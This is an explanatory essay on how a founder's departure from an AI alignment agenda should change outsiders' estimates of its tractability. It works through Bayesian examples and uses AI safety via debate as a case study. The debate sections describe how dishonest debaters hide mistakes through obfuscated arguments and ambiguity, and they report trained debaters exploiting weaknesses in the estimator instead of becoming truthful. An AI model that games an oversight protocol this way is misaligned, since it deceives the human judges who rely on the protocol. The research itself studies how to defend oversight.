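# A proponent's abandonment of an alignment agenda as evidence about its tractability

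## What does it mean to abandon an alignment agenda?

AI alignment is research on how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers intend. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) splits the work into two parts: training systems to be aligned, and gathering evidence about whether they are, so that people can govern them accordingly. Both are difficult because developers of modern systems train a neural network on examples and feedback instead of writing its behaviour rule by rule, and what the network learns can differ from what they intended. Many researchers fear that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would evade human control and do irreversible damage. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 papers from the field, describes the belief that alignment research can avert such a catastrophe as contested. It adds that whose values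 an AI system should follow has been examined too little.

Researchers usually organise this work into alignment agendas, which are sustained lines of research towards the goal, each with its own problems and methods. Some agendas begin with a document. In late 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, set out its own in *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, a founding text of what is now called agent foundations, the mathematical study of what reasoning, goals and decision-making are. Other agendas have no such text, and it takes some judgement to say where they begin and end. A 2025 review divided the field into about 70 agendas, and its *Methodology* page says that the work in an agenda may be linked by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators".

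### Why the field leans on founders

An agenda's leaders matter a good deal. On LessWrong, a web forum where much alignment research first appears, the index page *Research Agendas* includes entries that identify agendas by researcher, such as "Paul's research agenda FAQ" and "Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda". Here, a proponent is a researcher or team that created, led or publicly championed an agenda. An outsider is anyone who must judge the agenda without having worked on it closely, such as a funder, a newcomer choosing what to study, or a researcher in another area.

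Outsiders depend on proponents partly because there are so few people to ask. In 2023, Gavin Leech compiled an index of active agendas and estimated the full-time staff of each where he could. His estimates were 10 people for one approach to studying how structure forms in a network during training, 4 for the interactions between language models, and 1 for whether certain models learn to learn. Even the most ambitious kind of interpretability, which tries to reconstruct everything a network computes, had perhaps 80. The field has since grown by around 20% a year, according to the 2025 review, but the founder of a small agenda may still be one of the few people with a detailed opinion of it.

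An outsider also can't wait for a decisive experiment, because the systems that worry alignment researchers most are more capable than any that exist, and researchers disagree about how much success on present systems implies for later ones. If a technique works today, an optimist may regard it as most of the way to a solution, while a pessimist sees almost no evidence. Someone who wants to settle the matter for herself has to go through the agenda's assumptions, which is slow. One commenter on *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the LessWrong version of Leech's index, recalled writing an assessment of somebody else's agenda about three times, and said each took something like 100 hours just to state the disagreement clearly.

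Most outsiders therefore defer to some extent, meaning that they adopt another person's judgement because of who holds it, without assessing the reasons for it. A founder's continued work on an agenda becomes one of their reasons to take it seriously. When the founder stops, outsiders have to decide how good a reason that was.

### Four kinds of abandonment

Abandonment here means a proponent's decision to stop making an agenda a main focus, whether or not others continue it. The proponent may still have faith in the agenda, some work on it may continue, and the decision may be reversed. The definition therefore covers at least four different kinds of event.

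The leader of an agenda may shift focus to other work. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks compute. He then worked for the US government on evaluating advanced AI models, as the OpenAI Foundation recounted when he joined its board. Other researchers continued the agenda, which ARC says "developed quite a bit" over about 15 months, and ARC also launched a public contest to improve its estimation methods. Christiano has since returned to lead ARC, so an outsider who had taken his absence as a judgment against the agenda would have had to revise that conclusion.

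A team may deprioritise a method without abandoning its field of research. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers did this in 2025 with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal activity as a small number of active features that people might be able to interpret. In such a case, researchers can keep the same employer and the same wider aim, but outsiders who know the field mainly by its best-known tool may think the team has abandoned the whole field.

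An organisation may close a team whose members carry on the work elsewhere, as happened with agent foundations at MIRI in 2024. It then matters who made the decision, because the organisation that championed the agenda and the researchers who worked on it both count as proponents, and the researchers may think the managers are wrong. Headlines about a closure usually give only the organisation's judgement.

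Finally, work on an agenda may dwindle without an announcement. In *New paper* (2016), a notice on its website, MIRI introduced a second agenda, "Alignment for advanced machine learning systems", and promised it about half of its researchers' time. Jessica Taylor, who officially led the agenda, spent most of the following months on other things. In *Research Agendas*, under the date 1 June 2017, she explained why she was no longer working on it, speaking for herself and not for MIRI. Without her explanation, outsiders would have had only the 2016 promise and a shortage of papers to go by.

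It is hard to tell whether an agenda is fading or its researchers are just working quietly. The 2025 review moved agendas known to be inactive into a section called "Graveyard" and separately listed groups that were active but had published nothing that year. In most cases, its compilers also asked the people concerned whether they had missed something. Few outsiders check this carefully. Leech complained in 2023 that the field had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why", or of which agendas had only changed their names.

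Ideas can also outlive their research programme. A quantiliser is a proposed AI system that chooses at random among the better options in a set people already consider fairly safe, instead of searching for the best one. Little research now goes on under that name, but developers who train language models by trial and error often penalise the model for straying too far from its earlier behaviour, which has a similar effect. They adopted the penalty mainly because the models' output became incoherent without it.

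### What a departure might be evidence for

Outsiders usually want to know whether the agenda is tractable. Tractability here means how much progress towards the agenda's purpose one should expect from a given amount of further work. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* uses the word somewhat differently, for open problems that "are concrete and admit immediate progress". An agenda can be tractable in one sense but not the other. A mathematician may solve a concrete problem every month without getting any nearer to an aligned AI system, and an agenda with no obvious place to start may still yield progress after a few years of patient effort.

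"It isn't tractable" is still too vague for weighing evidence, because a departure might support any of these claims:

- The agenda cannot work even in principle. Its central assumption is false, or the thing it seeks does not exist.
- It cannot work before powerful AI arrives. This depends on timelines, i.e. estimates of how long it will be until AI systems reach a given high level of capability.
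- This team could not make it work. The researchers lacked a skill, enough computing power, or the right idea.
- Something else is now a better use of this team's time.

If the agenda is impossible in principle, no further work will achieve its purpose, whoever does it. If it is merely too slow, a large enough increase in staff or a delay in the arrival of powerful AI might rescue it. A failure peculiar to one team should worry that team's funder much more than it should worry a newcomer with different skills. A researcher can also leave a project that is going as well as she expected because another has started to look better, so her departure need not be bad news about the agenda.

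Suppose three mathematicians are trying to prove that a certain way of training AI can never produce a system that hides its goals. They expect powerful AI in five years and think a proof would be useless after that. Then they stop and go to work on software that monitors AI systems for suspicious behaviour. They would very probably have stayed if they had thought the proof was two years away, so their departure is strong evidence that it is out of reach in the time available. But it is almost no evidence about whether the proof exists, because they would have left whether it needed fifteen years or was impossible.

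Real departures usually involve several of these claims at once, as Taylor's did. She attributed the slow progress mainly to the difficulty of the problems. She had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, though she had no strong intuition that they could be solved, and she came to suspect that some could not be stated properly without new philosophical ideas. That is evidence against quick success, but hardly against success in principle. She also leaned towards theory, and the problems turned out not to suit a purely theoretical approach, so experimenters might conceivably have got further. She expected more from her other work, part of which was on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, but she still recommended the 2016 paper to people new to the field as an introduction to a way of thinking about alignment.

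### Bayes' rule in odds form

How strongly a departure supports a claim is a question of probability, and there is a standard way to work it out. Bayes' rule is a theorem for revising the probability of a hypothesis after an observation. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

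posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not H), is how many times more probable the observation E is if the hypothesis H is true than if H is false. The vertical bar means "given". A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

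In this example, an agenda is tractable if five more years of work by a team of the present size would yield a method developers could use. An outsider thinks there is a 20% probability that the agenda is tractable. She also thinks its founder has a 20% chance of leaving within the next few years if it is tractable, since people leave good projects too, and a 50% chance if it is intractable. Then the founder leaves. The likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4, which means the departure is 2.5 times as probable if the agenda is intractable. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 0.4 gives odds of 1 to 10, so the probability that the agenda is tractable falls to 1/11, or about 9%.

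Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 100 such agendas, 20 are tractable and 4 of those lose their founders, while 80 are intractable and 40 of those do. So 4 of the 44 departures, about 9%, are from tractable agendas. Founders stay on 16 tractable agendas and 40 intractable ones, so an agenda whose founder has stayed has a 16/56 chance of being tractable, about 29%. An outsider who would lower her estimate if the founder left should therefore raise it somewhat if the founder is still there after the same period.

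All of these inputs are invented, and most of the difficulty in a real case lies in choosing them. But the arithmetic shows why it matters which claim one is testing. Suppose the three mathematicians had a 90% chance of leaving if no proof was within reach in five years, for whatever reason, and a 10% chance if one was. The likelihood ratio for "out of reach" is then 9. To find the ratio for "no such proof exists", the outsider must also guess how likely it is that a proof would be found within five years if one exists. If she guesses 10%, the chance that the mathematicians leave given that a proof exists is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. If no proof exists, it is 0.9, so the ratio is 0.9 / 0.82, or about 1.1. If she started with a 50% probability that a proof exists, their departure would cut her probability of getting one within five years from 5% to about 0.6%, but raise her probability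 that none exists from 50% to only 52%.

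## What does a proponent know that outsiders do not?

When a founder leaves, outsiders learn about her agenda only if she knew more about it than they did or understood it better. Economists use the term "private signal" for information that its holder has and observers lack, and in research much of this information is about failure.

Suppose a team is trying to build a lie detector for language models. It has published two papers, each on a design that failed, and its unpublished notes describe eight more failures. Assume that, before any design was tested, there was a 50% chance that the general approach was sound. If it is sound, each design has a 20% chance of working, independently of the rest. If it isn't, none can work. Two failures have a probability of 0.8², or 0.64, if the approach is sound and 1 if it isn't, so someone who has read only the papers should put the probability that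 the approach is sound at 0.64 / 1.64, or 39%. The team has seen ten failures, which have a probability of only 0.11 if the approach is sound, so it should put the probability at about 10%.

The notes also show which variants the team has already tried. A reader of the two papers may think of an obvious improvement and conclude that the agenda is still promising, without knowing that the team already tried it as their fourth design. The researchers also know how fast the work has gone compared with what they expected. A theorem that appears after two years looks like progress to outsiders, but it may have disappointed researchers who had expected it to take three months.

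An experienced team may also know why its attempts failed. Ten designs might fail for ten unrelated reasons, such as a programming error or too little data, and the eleventh could still be worth building. But the team might notice that all ten failed for the same reason, perhaps that a language model's internal activity is much the same when it lies as when it plays a character who lies. The failures would then not be independent, contrary to the assumption in the calculation. The team could predict, without building them, which further designs would fail, and could describe what a successful one would have to do differently.

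### Why dead ends stay private

Competition gives researchers one reason to keep quiet. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models two firms that start out on the same risky project, such as a new kind of drug, which may lead to a large prize or a dead end. They can also pursue a safe project with a smaller but certain prize. The first firm to succeed at either project takes that project's whole prize. Each firm can see the other's successes, because they end in patents, but not its failures or current work.

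A firm that reaches the dead end therefore moves to the safe project without telling anyone. It has that project to itself while its rival keeps looking for a drug that doesn't exist.

The secrecy can also make a firm give up too soon. If the risky project is good, a rival that has announced nothing has found nothing. If it is a dead end, the rival may have found nothing, or may have found the dead end and left. Silence for a time t is therefore 1 + λt times as probable if the project is a dead end as if it is good, where λ is the rate at which the rival gets results, good or bad. In a pharmaceutical example from Akcigit and Liu, the weaker firm starts with a 17% probability that the project is good, and its rival gets 0.065 results a month. After 36 months, silence is 3.34 times as probable for a dead end, so the probability that the project is good has fallen to about 6%. The weaker firm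 then switches to the safe project, even though the drug may exist.

In this example, the two firms together spend 14.9 years on risky research for each risky drug that succeeds, compared with 11 years if they shared their failures. The loss hardly depends on how profitable the safe project is. Even if the safe prize exceeds the cost of winning it by only $1, secrecy destroys about 12% of the value the firms could have produced by cooperating. If the safe project is worth nothing, the firms have no reason to hide their failures. Akcigit and Liu suggested that a firm reporting a dead end receive a payment from its competitor, and calculated that quite small payments would be enough.

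The model is simple, and its numbers come from one industry. Alignment researchers mostly want other teams to succeed, so they have less reason than a drug company to hide a dead end, although they compete for grants, staff and credit. Some withhold results on principle, as MIRI did when it stopped publishing by default.

Scientists with no patent to protect often stay silent as well. After the psychologist Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed in the "power pose" effects she had reported, Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues invited other psychologists to disown findings of their own. Their Loss-of-Confidence Project, described in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021), received 13 statements. In one, Stefan Schmukle explained that he had looked for a link between finger length and a psychological test in four ways. He found a significant link among men in only one, and reported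 only that one. Readers of his article could not have known about the other three.

The project's organisers also ran an anonymous survey, which they advertised on social media and academic mailing lists. Of the 316 scientists who completed it, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings, and another 14% weren't sure whether they had. Only 17% of these losses of confidence were public. Among those who had kept theirs private, 68% said they did not feel sure enough to go further, 46% thought disclosure unnecessary because the finding had attracted little attention, 33% worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings, and 24% worried about how others would see it.

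These respondents were not a representative sample, and people with doubts about their own work may have been more willing to answer. A single finding is also narrower than an agenda. But the most common reason for staying silent probably applies even more strongly to founders, because a sense that an agenda is stalling is harder to defend in print than an error in a statistical test. A founder may leave because of such a doubt long before she can explain it in writing to her own satisfaction.

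Rohrer and colleagues point out that authors have special access to information about their findings, though no special authority over them. Authors also tend to favour their own work, so if one of them loses confidence in a finding, the evidence against it may be particularly strong.

### Testing AI safety via debate

Research on AI safety via debate shows what a proponent's private knowledge can look like once she publishes it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complex for a person to check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from programming:

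1. One AI system submits a large change to a program, and a second system reviews it.
2. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
3. The first system defends the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a library of code written elsewhere.
4. The first system cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the installed version doesn't match it.
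5. A person checks which version is installed, and the system that was right receives a reward.

The judge doesn't have to understand the rest of the program. After training on many such debates, both systems should have learned that honest answers are the easiest to defend.

Debate is attractive because the judge examines only one path through an argument that might have millions of branches. Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge with modest computing power could use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though it may need an enormous amount of time. Their proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

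Beth Barnes, a researcher at OpenAI, worked with Christiano on experiments in which people played the part of the AI systems. She described them in an interview with Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast on alignment. Debaters who knew physics argued about physics problems in front of judges the researchers had hired through an online marketplace, who knew little about the subject. The researchers looked for ways a dishonest debater could win, then changed the rules to prevent them.

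In a free discussion, a dishonest debater could dodge every criticism or claim that the mistake was on the other side. The researchers therefore let debaters choose which claim to examine next, but deducted a small part of their score each time. A debater who knows where the mistake is can recover those points by leading the judge to it, while one who has invented the mistake keeps losing points.

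Another trick depended on ambiguity. In a problem about melting icebergs, a debater included the air bubble in "the iceberg" only when that suited its argument. The remedy was a form of cross-examination possible only with AI systems, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater from earlier in the debate. That copy can't tailor its answers to arguments that came later.

### The mistake that neither side can find

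No change to the debate rules solved the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that an enormous number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the claim is false, but nobody knows a practical way to find the factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of the ten claims must be false, but the honest debater can only guess which. Whichever range the honest debater picks, the dishonest one divides it into ten again. After six rounds, the chance that the honest debater has picked the right range every time is one in a million, so the judge will almost certainly be looking at a true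 claim.

The physics debaters found that they could get the same effect without arguments about factors, which a judge might learn to distrust. They used ordinary-looking claims about physics, in which there had to be a mistake somewhere but the honest debater couldn't say where. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so a dishonest debater can always object that one of the steps is probably wrong. In both cases the judge checks a step and finds nothing wrong with it. "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) had acknowledged that honest play might sometimes demand impossible amounts of computation. The experiments suggested that a dishonest debater could cause this on purpose, and in ordinary subjects.

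Barnes linked the problem to a kind of knowledge that debate handles badly. Someone may trust a method because it has worked on the problems she has tried, without being able to say why it works. To show in a debate that the method works, she would have to go back through all those problems. A founder's doubts about her agenda may rest on the same kind of knowledge, so she could be right and still be unable to explain her reasons.

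Barnes did end her own experiments, and in April 2021 she told Filan that she was "not actually working on debate anymore". She explained that she and her colleagues had solved several problems by adjusting the rules, but had become convinced that this one needed a completely different approach and had moved on. Christiano had some ideas for such an approach, called imitative generalisation. It searches for instructions that people find plausible in themselves and that also help them answer correctly on examples with known answers. Barnes was not exactly working on that either. Christiano had by then left OpenAI and was setting up a new organisation, which may have affected the timing, though Barnes did not say so.

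She and her colleagues had "eyeballed" the obfuscated arguments without testing systematically whether people could tell them from honest ones. She called the result "really not very solid" and hoped that somebody else would check it. She also said that she and Christiano mostly didn't expect developers to train AI systems by debate. They studied it because it was easier to test on people than a related method, amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by handing parts of it to AI assistants. She thought Irving had more hope of using debate itself. So her departure was reasonable evidence that debate could not do what its proponents had hoped, which was to reveal everything an AI system knows, but much weaker evidence that it was useless.

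### What others did with the obstacle

Once the problem was public, other researchers could look for a way round it. In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind, working with Irving and others, avoided it by making debaters write out the whole argument, so they had no branching tree in which to hide a mistake. This only works if the argument is short enough to write out, so it loses much of what made debate attractive.

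Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and Irving introduced with Georgios Piliouras in 2025, allows branching arguments again. One AI system, the prover, breaks a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, states a probability that each part is true and doesn't have to choose one to attack. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. If the prover has the direction right, it gains points in proportion to the error; otherwise it loses points. The process repeats with the part it picked until a person judges the last one.

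Suppose one of four parts is false and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 75% probability. If the prover picks a part at random and says the estimate is too low, it will be right three times in four, gaining 0.25, and wrong once in four, losing 0.75, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator doesn't have to find the false part to achieve this, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that it can do something similar against any dishonest prover. The extra computing power it needs is manageable as long as each claim has only a few parts.

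An honest prover can also win if it can answer every question its own argument raises and the argument is stable. Stability means that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small.

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. A proof with 99 necessary steps has a ρ of 99, and a 1% doubt about each step could mean that the conclusion is almost certainly wrong.

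If a true claim has only unstable arguments in its favour, the prover loses, because the rules can't distinguish those arguments from obfuscated ones. The new method therefore stops the dishonest arguments that Barnes and Christiano found, but it also defeats honest arguments that are unstable. Nobody has established how many important questions have stable arguments.

The 2025 work also had a fault, because its main theorem relied on a mistaken definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the mistake, and they are now co-authors of the paper, in a version dated July 2026. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which the three published with Brown-Cohen in October, gives a simpler method for the same class of arguments. The second debater can either show that the argument is unstable, and win at once, or pick a part at random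 according to a formula. If the first debater is lying, each pick has a probability of at least 1/ρ of selecting a lie.

With a ρ of 4 and an argument three levels deep, a single debate exposes a false claim at least one time in 64, so a few hundred debates would almost certainly expose it. If every claim in the argument had 99 parts, checking the whole argument would mean looking at 970,299 parts. The guarantee also holds for each question separately, whereas the 2025 guarantee holds only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better if it can only ask the human judge questions and receive answers. Anyone who wants debate to cover unstable arguments will have to assume something more about how people judge.

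These theorems concern the best strategies, which AI systems might not learn. Experiments with language models as both debaters and judges have given some evidence that debate makes weaker judges more accurate. But when Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long passages of text, the systems did not become more truthful. Instead, they exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way language models learn. Both systems, though, began as a language model with only about a billion parameters, which sometimes failed to state a valid probability, so the experiment is a poor guide to what stronger systems would do. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that research on supervising AI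 systems should centre on learning.

Irving might have returned to the problem even if Barnes had left without explaining why, since he had known about the underlying weakness from the start. But outsiders who knew only that she had stopped would have had nothing to test. They could have guessed that debate was impossible, too slow, or just less interesting to her than something else, and no experiment or proof could have shown which guess was right. Because she and Christiano published a claim about arguments, someone who has never heard of either of them can look for obfuscation in new debates, work out when it arises, or find the mistake in someone else's solution.

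## How much should one departure change an outsider's estimate?

Most founders who leave an agenda explain less than Barnes and Christiano did. Often an outsider learns only that the founder has moved on, and must decide from that alone how far to lower her estimate. That depends on how often founders leave agendas that are going well, which is easier to judge if she separates their possible reasons for leaving.

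### Two ways to leave

Let u be the probability that, over some period, a founder leaves for a reason unrelated to whether the agenda is tractable. His wife's new job in another country might be one. Let d be the probability that he leaves because the agenda has disappointed him. By definition, u is the same for tractable and intractable agendas, but d is higher for intractable ones because more goes wrong with them.

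The founder stays only if he escapes both. If the two causes are independent, the probability of that is (1 − u)(1 − d), so

P(founder leaves) = 1 − (1 − u)(1 − d)

Statisticians call this kind of formula a noisy-OR. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the usual way to combine several causes of one effect. The formula assumes that no cause changes the strength of another.

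The outsider applies the formula once for each hypothesis. She starts with a 30% probability that the agenda is tractable, again judged by what five more years of work would yield. She puts u at 0.1 for the next three years. She puts d at 0.2 if the agenda is tractable, since even a tractable agenda can have bad years, and at 0.7 if it is intractable. The founder's chance of leaving is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 if the agenda is tractable and 1 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.73 if it isn't.

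If he leaves, the likelihood ratio in favour of intractability is 0.73 / 0.28, or about 2.6. Her prior odds on tractability were 3 to 7. Dividing them by 2.6 gives odds of about 1 to 6, so her estimate falls from 30% to 14%.

Other inputs give quite different answers from the same 30% prior:

| Situation | u | d if tractable | d if intractable | Likelihood ratio for leaving | Estimate if he leaves | Estimate if he stays |
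|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 14% | 53% |
| Founders often leave for unrelated causes | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 23% | 53% |
| The team would probably fail anyway | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 27% | 36% |

When u is 0.5, the founder may be just as disappointed as before, but half of all founders would have left anyway, so his departure is much weaker evidence. This also limits the update. Even if founders always gave up on intractable agendas and never gave up on tractable ones, the ratio could not exceed 1/u. When u is 0.5, the maximum is 2, and no departure could lower the outsider's estimate below about 18%. She can work out the maximum ratio from how often people in similar jobs move on, without knowing anything about the agenda.

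In the bottom row, unrelated departures are rare again, but the team would fail at many problems that somebody else could solve, so the founder is nearly as likely to give up on a tractable agenda as on an intractable one. Paul Christiano has made a similar argument about MIRI. Such an argument can be correct even if the founder left purely because the work was going badly and said so.

### What staying should do to the estimate

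The last column of the table follows from a rule that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, named conservation of expected evidence. The probability of a hypothesis H is the probability that H is true and some event E happens, plus the probability that H is true and E doesn't happen. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, rewrote this as

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

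The outsider's estimate before an observation must equal the average of her possible estimates after it, weighted by the probability of each outcome. In the original example, the founder's overall chance of leaving is 0.3 × 0.28 + 0.7 × 0.73, or 59.5%. The outsider has a 59.5% chance of ending at 14.1% and a 40.5% chance of ending at 53.3%, and the weighted average is 30%, which is her prior. If her two estimates don't average out to her prior in this way, at least one of them is wrong.

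Yudkowsky's example of people breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Spee complained in 1631 that accusers took an evil life as proof of witchcraft, and a good life as proof too, since witches try to seem virtuous. An outsider makes the same mistake if she would have taken the founder's departure as a sign that the agenda was dead and his staying as a sign that he was stubborn. She can believe that his staying would mean little because stubborn founders nearly always stay, but only if she also thought he was unlikely to leave.

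If a founder stays, the estimate rises to 53% whether u is 0.1 or 0.5, because the factor 1 − u appears in the probability of staying under both hypotheses and cancels. Unrelated causes make a founder less likely to stay, but they don't change how much staying should raise the estimate.

It is easy to overlook a founder's staying as evidence, because nobody announces it. If he stays for three years and leaves during the next three, and the same probabilities apply to both periods, the outsider's estimate should rise from 30% to 53% and then fall back to just over 30%. If she ignored the first period, she would end at 14%. The probabilities may well change, since disappointment can take years to build up, and in that case the early years of staying should raise her estimate less. But her prior for any period should always be her estimate just before it began, including anything she had learned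 from the founder's staying until then.

As a precaution, an outsider can write down two estimates of the agenda's tractability while the founder is still there, one for if the founder leaves and one for if the founder stays. In *Calibrate Your Ad Response*, the economist Robin Hanson recommends a similar discipline to people watching advertisements. He argues that a viewer may think better of a car because its maker chose to show her an advertisement, but only if she thinks worse of it when the maker chooses not to.

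### When another cause comes to light

An outsider may later learn of a cause for the departure that is unrelated to the agenda's tractability. Cruz and colleagues illustrate how the outsider should then reason with an invented tropical disease, Ling fever, which several types of mosquito carry. Someone who falls ill has reason to suspect a bite from each type. If a test then shows that an infected mosquito of one type bit her, she has less reason to suspect the others. Researchers call this explaining away. *Explaining 'explaining away'* (Wellman and Henrion, 1993) defines it as a pattern of reasoning in which confirming one cause reduces the need to invoke alternatives.

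In the original example, the outsider initially gave the founder a 55% chance of becoming disappointed enough to leave, averaged over the two hypotheses. His departure raised that to 92%. If she learns that his wife took a job abroad, and that he would have gone with her however well the research was going, the probability that he was disappointed drops back to 55%. Her estimate that the agenda is tractable returns from 14% to 30%. Cruz and colleagues make the general point that when a known cause is enough to produce the effect by itself, the probability of any other cause returns fully to its baseline.

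His wife's job explains the founder's departure, so the departure is no longer bad news about the agenda, but the job isn't good news either. He may also have been disappointed, and might have left six months later if she had stayed put.

Many explanations account for a departure only in part. For example, the founder may have had an offer that half of all contented founders would have accepted. If the outsider ignores other unrelated causes, she can set u to 0.5, which gives an estimate of 23%, as in the second row of the table. If she can rule out every unrelated cause, she should instead divide her odds by 0.7 / 0.2, or 3.5, and her estimate falls to 11%.

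A new explanation can also make disappointment more likely. Wellman and Henrion note that confirming one cause sometimes increases belief in another, and a job offer might do this. Suppose that without an offer, a disappointed founder has a 40% chance of leaving and a contented one 10%, a ratio of 4. An attractive offer might raise these to 90% and 80%, and the departure would then be almost no evidence of disappointment. An offer of a dull, badly paid job might instead raise the disappointed founder's chance to 90% and leave the contented one's at 10%. The ratio would then be 9, so an outsider who hears about the offer should become more confident that the founder was disappointed.

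The causes may also tend to occur together, in which case evidence of one is a reason to suspect another. For example, exhaustion might accompany disappointment if it comes from years of failed experiments.

People tend to explain away in the right direction, but Cruz and colleagues report that people often adjust by less than the probabilities require. An outsider who has lowered her estimate to 14% may therefore not raise it enough when she hears about the job abroad.

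### Verdicts against interest

The argument so far would apply to any well-informed employee, but the founder has probably spent years on the agenda, and his reputation may depend on it. If he gives up on it, that seems like worse news than if a neutral expert did, just as it does when authors lose confidence in their own findings.

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in the choice of advisers. Calvert's *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) argues that a rational decision-maker can sometimes do best by listening to sources that share her leanings, even if they cost no less than others and she doesn't value biased advice for its own sake. Letterie and Swank's *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (1997) uses a simple model based on Calvert's work to show where the value of such advice comes from.

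In their model, a policy-maker is considering a project whose net benefit θ is uncertain, and every value between −t and t is equally probable. An adviser knows θ. He also gains an extra amount a if the project goes ahead, and everybody knows how much. He can say only "good" or "bad", and he says "bad" when the project is so poor that his extra gain wouldn't make up for it, i.e. when θ is below −a. The average value of θ is then

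- −(t + a) / 2 if he says "bad"
- (t − a) / 2 if he says "good"

When t is 10, "bad" from a neutral adviser implies an average value of −5, and "good" implies 5. If the adviser stands to gain 6, his "bad" implies an average of −8, because he would accept anything better than −6, and his "good" implies only 2. He says "good" 80% of the time, so the average change in the listener's estimate is zero, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

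The founder's position is much like this adviser's. If he is known to love his agenda, his continued work on it is weak evidence that it's tractable, and his departure is strong evidence that it isn't. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies Calvert's reasoning to three historical foreign policy decisions and argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader about a proposal in a way that a neutral adviser's can't.

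Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, tested whether people understand this. They asked 201 Americans to guess the colour of a ball drawn from an urn after consulting one of two experts. Some of the experts knew the colour and told the truth. The rest didn't know it and always named the colour they favoured. So if an expert who favours blue says "red", the ball is certainly red.

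In one version, eight of the ten balls were blue. The expert biased towards blue knew the answer 30% of the time, and the expert biased towards red knew it 70% of the time. The second expert looks better but is useless here, because the ball is still more likely to be blue even after he says "red". A sensible participant would guess blue whatever he said and be right 80% of the time. With the first expert, she would guess red only when he said "red" and be right 86% of the time. Participants chose the first expert in only 24% of decisions. They did much the same when six balls were blue and the more reliable expert really was the better choice. Montanari and Nunnari conclude that people pay too much attention to an expert's reliability and too little to what was probable beforehand. Outsiders who know that a founder is brilliant may similarly overlook how likely the agenda seemed to succeed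 before he left.

Newspaper readers seem to do better in at least one respect, because they give more weight to an endorsement that goes against a newspaper's leanings. *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) used surveys of about 32,000 people during the 2000 and 2004 American presidential campaigns to compare readers' voting intentions before and after their newspaper endorsed a candidate. An endorsement of the Democrat moved readers less if it came from a left-leaning newspaper than from a neutral or right-leaning one, and the reverse held for endorsements of Republicans. According to the Brown Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements affect election study shows* (2008), unsurprising endorsements changed voters' preferences by less than 1%, and surprising ones by up to 3%. These results don't show whether readers give surprising endorsements the right weight.

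A departure is more ambiguous than an expert who says "red", because the founder might leave for an unrelated reason even if he would never give up on a tractable agenda (d = 0). If u is 0.1, and d is 0.7 for an intractable agenda, the ratio is 7.3 and the outsider's estimate falls to about 6%. That is less than half of the 14% in the original example, but well short of certainty.

### How reluctant are researchers to stop?

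The argument from interest depends on researchers finding it hard to abandon their own projects. The evidence for this is fairly good, although most of it comes from the drug industry.

Five years already spent on a theory can't be recovered, so they shouldn't affect the decision to spend a sixth, but they often do. In a 1976 laboratory experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw found that people were more committed to an imaginary research project if they had chosen it themselves, and that bad news about it could strengthen their commitment.

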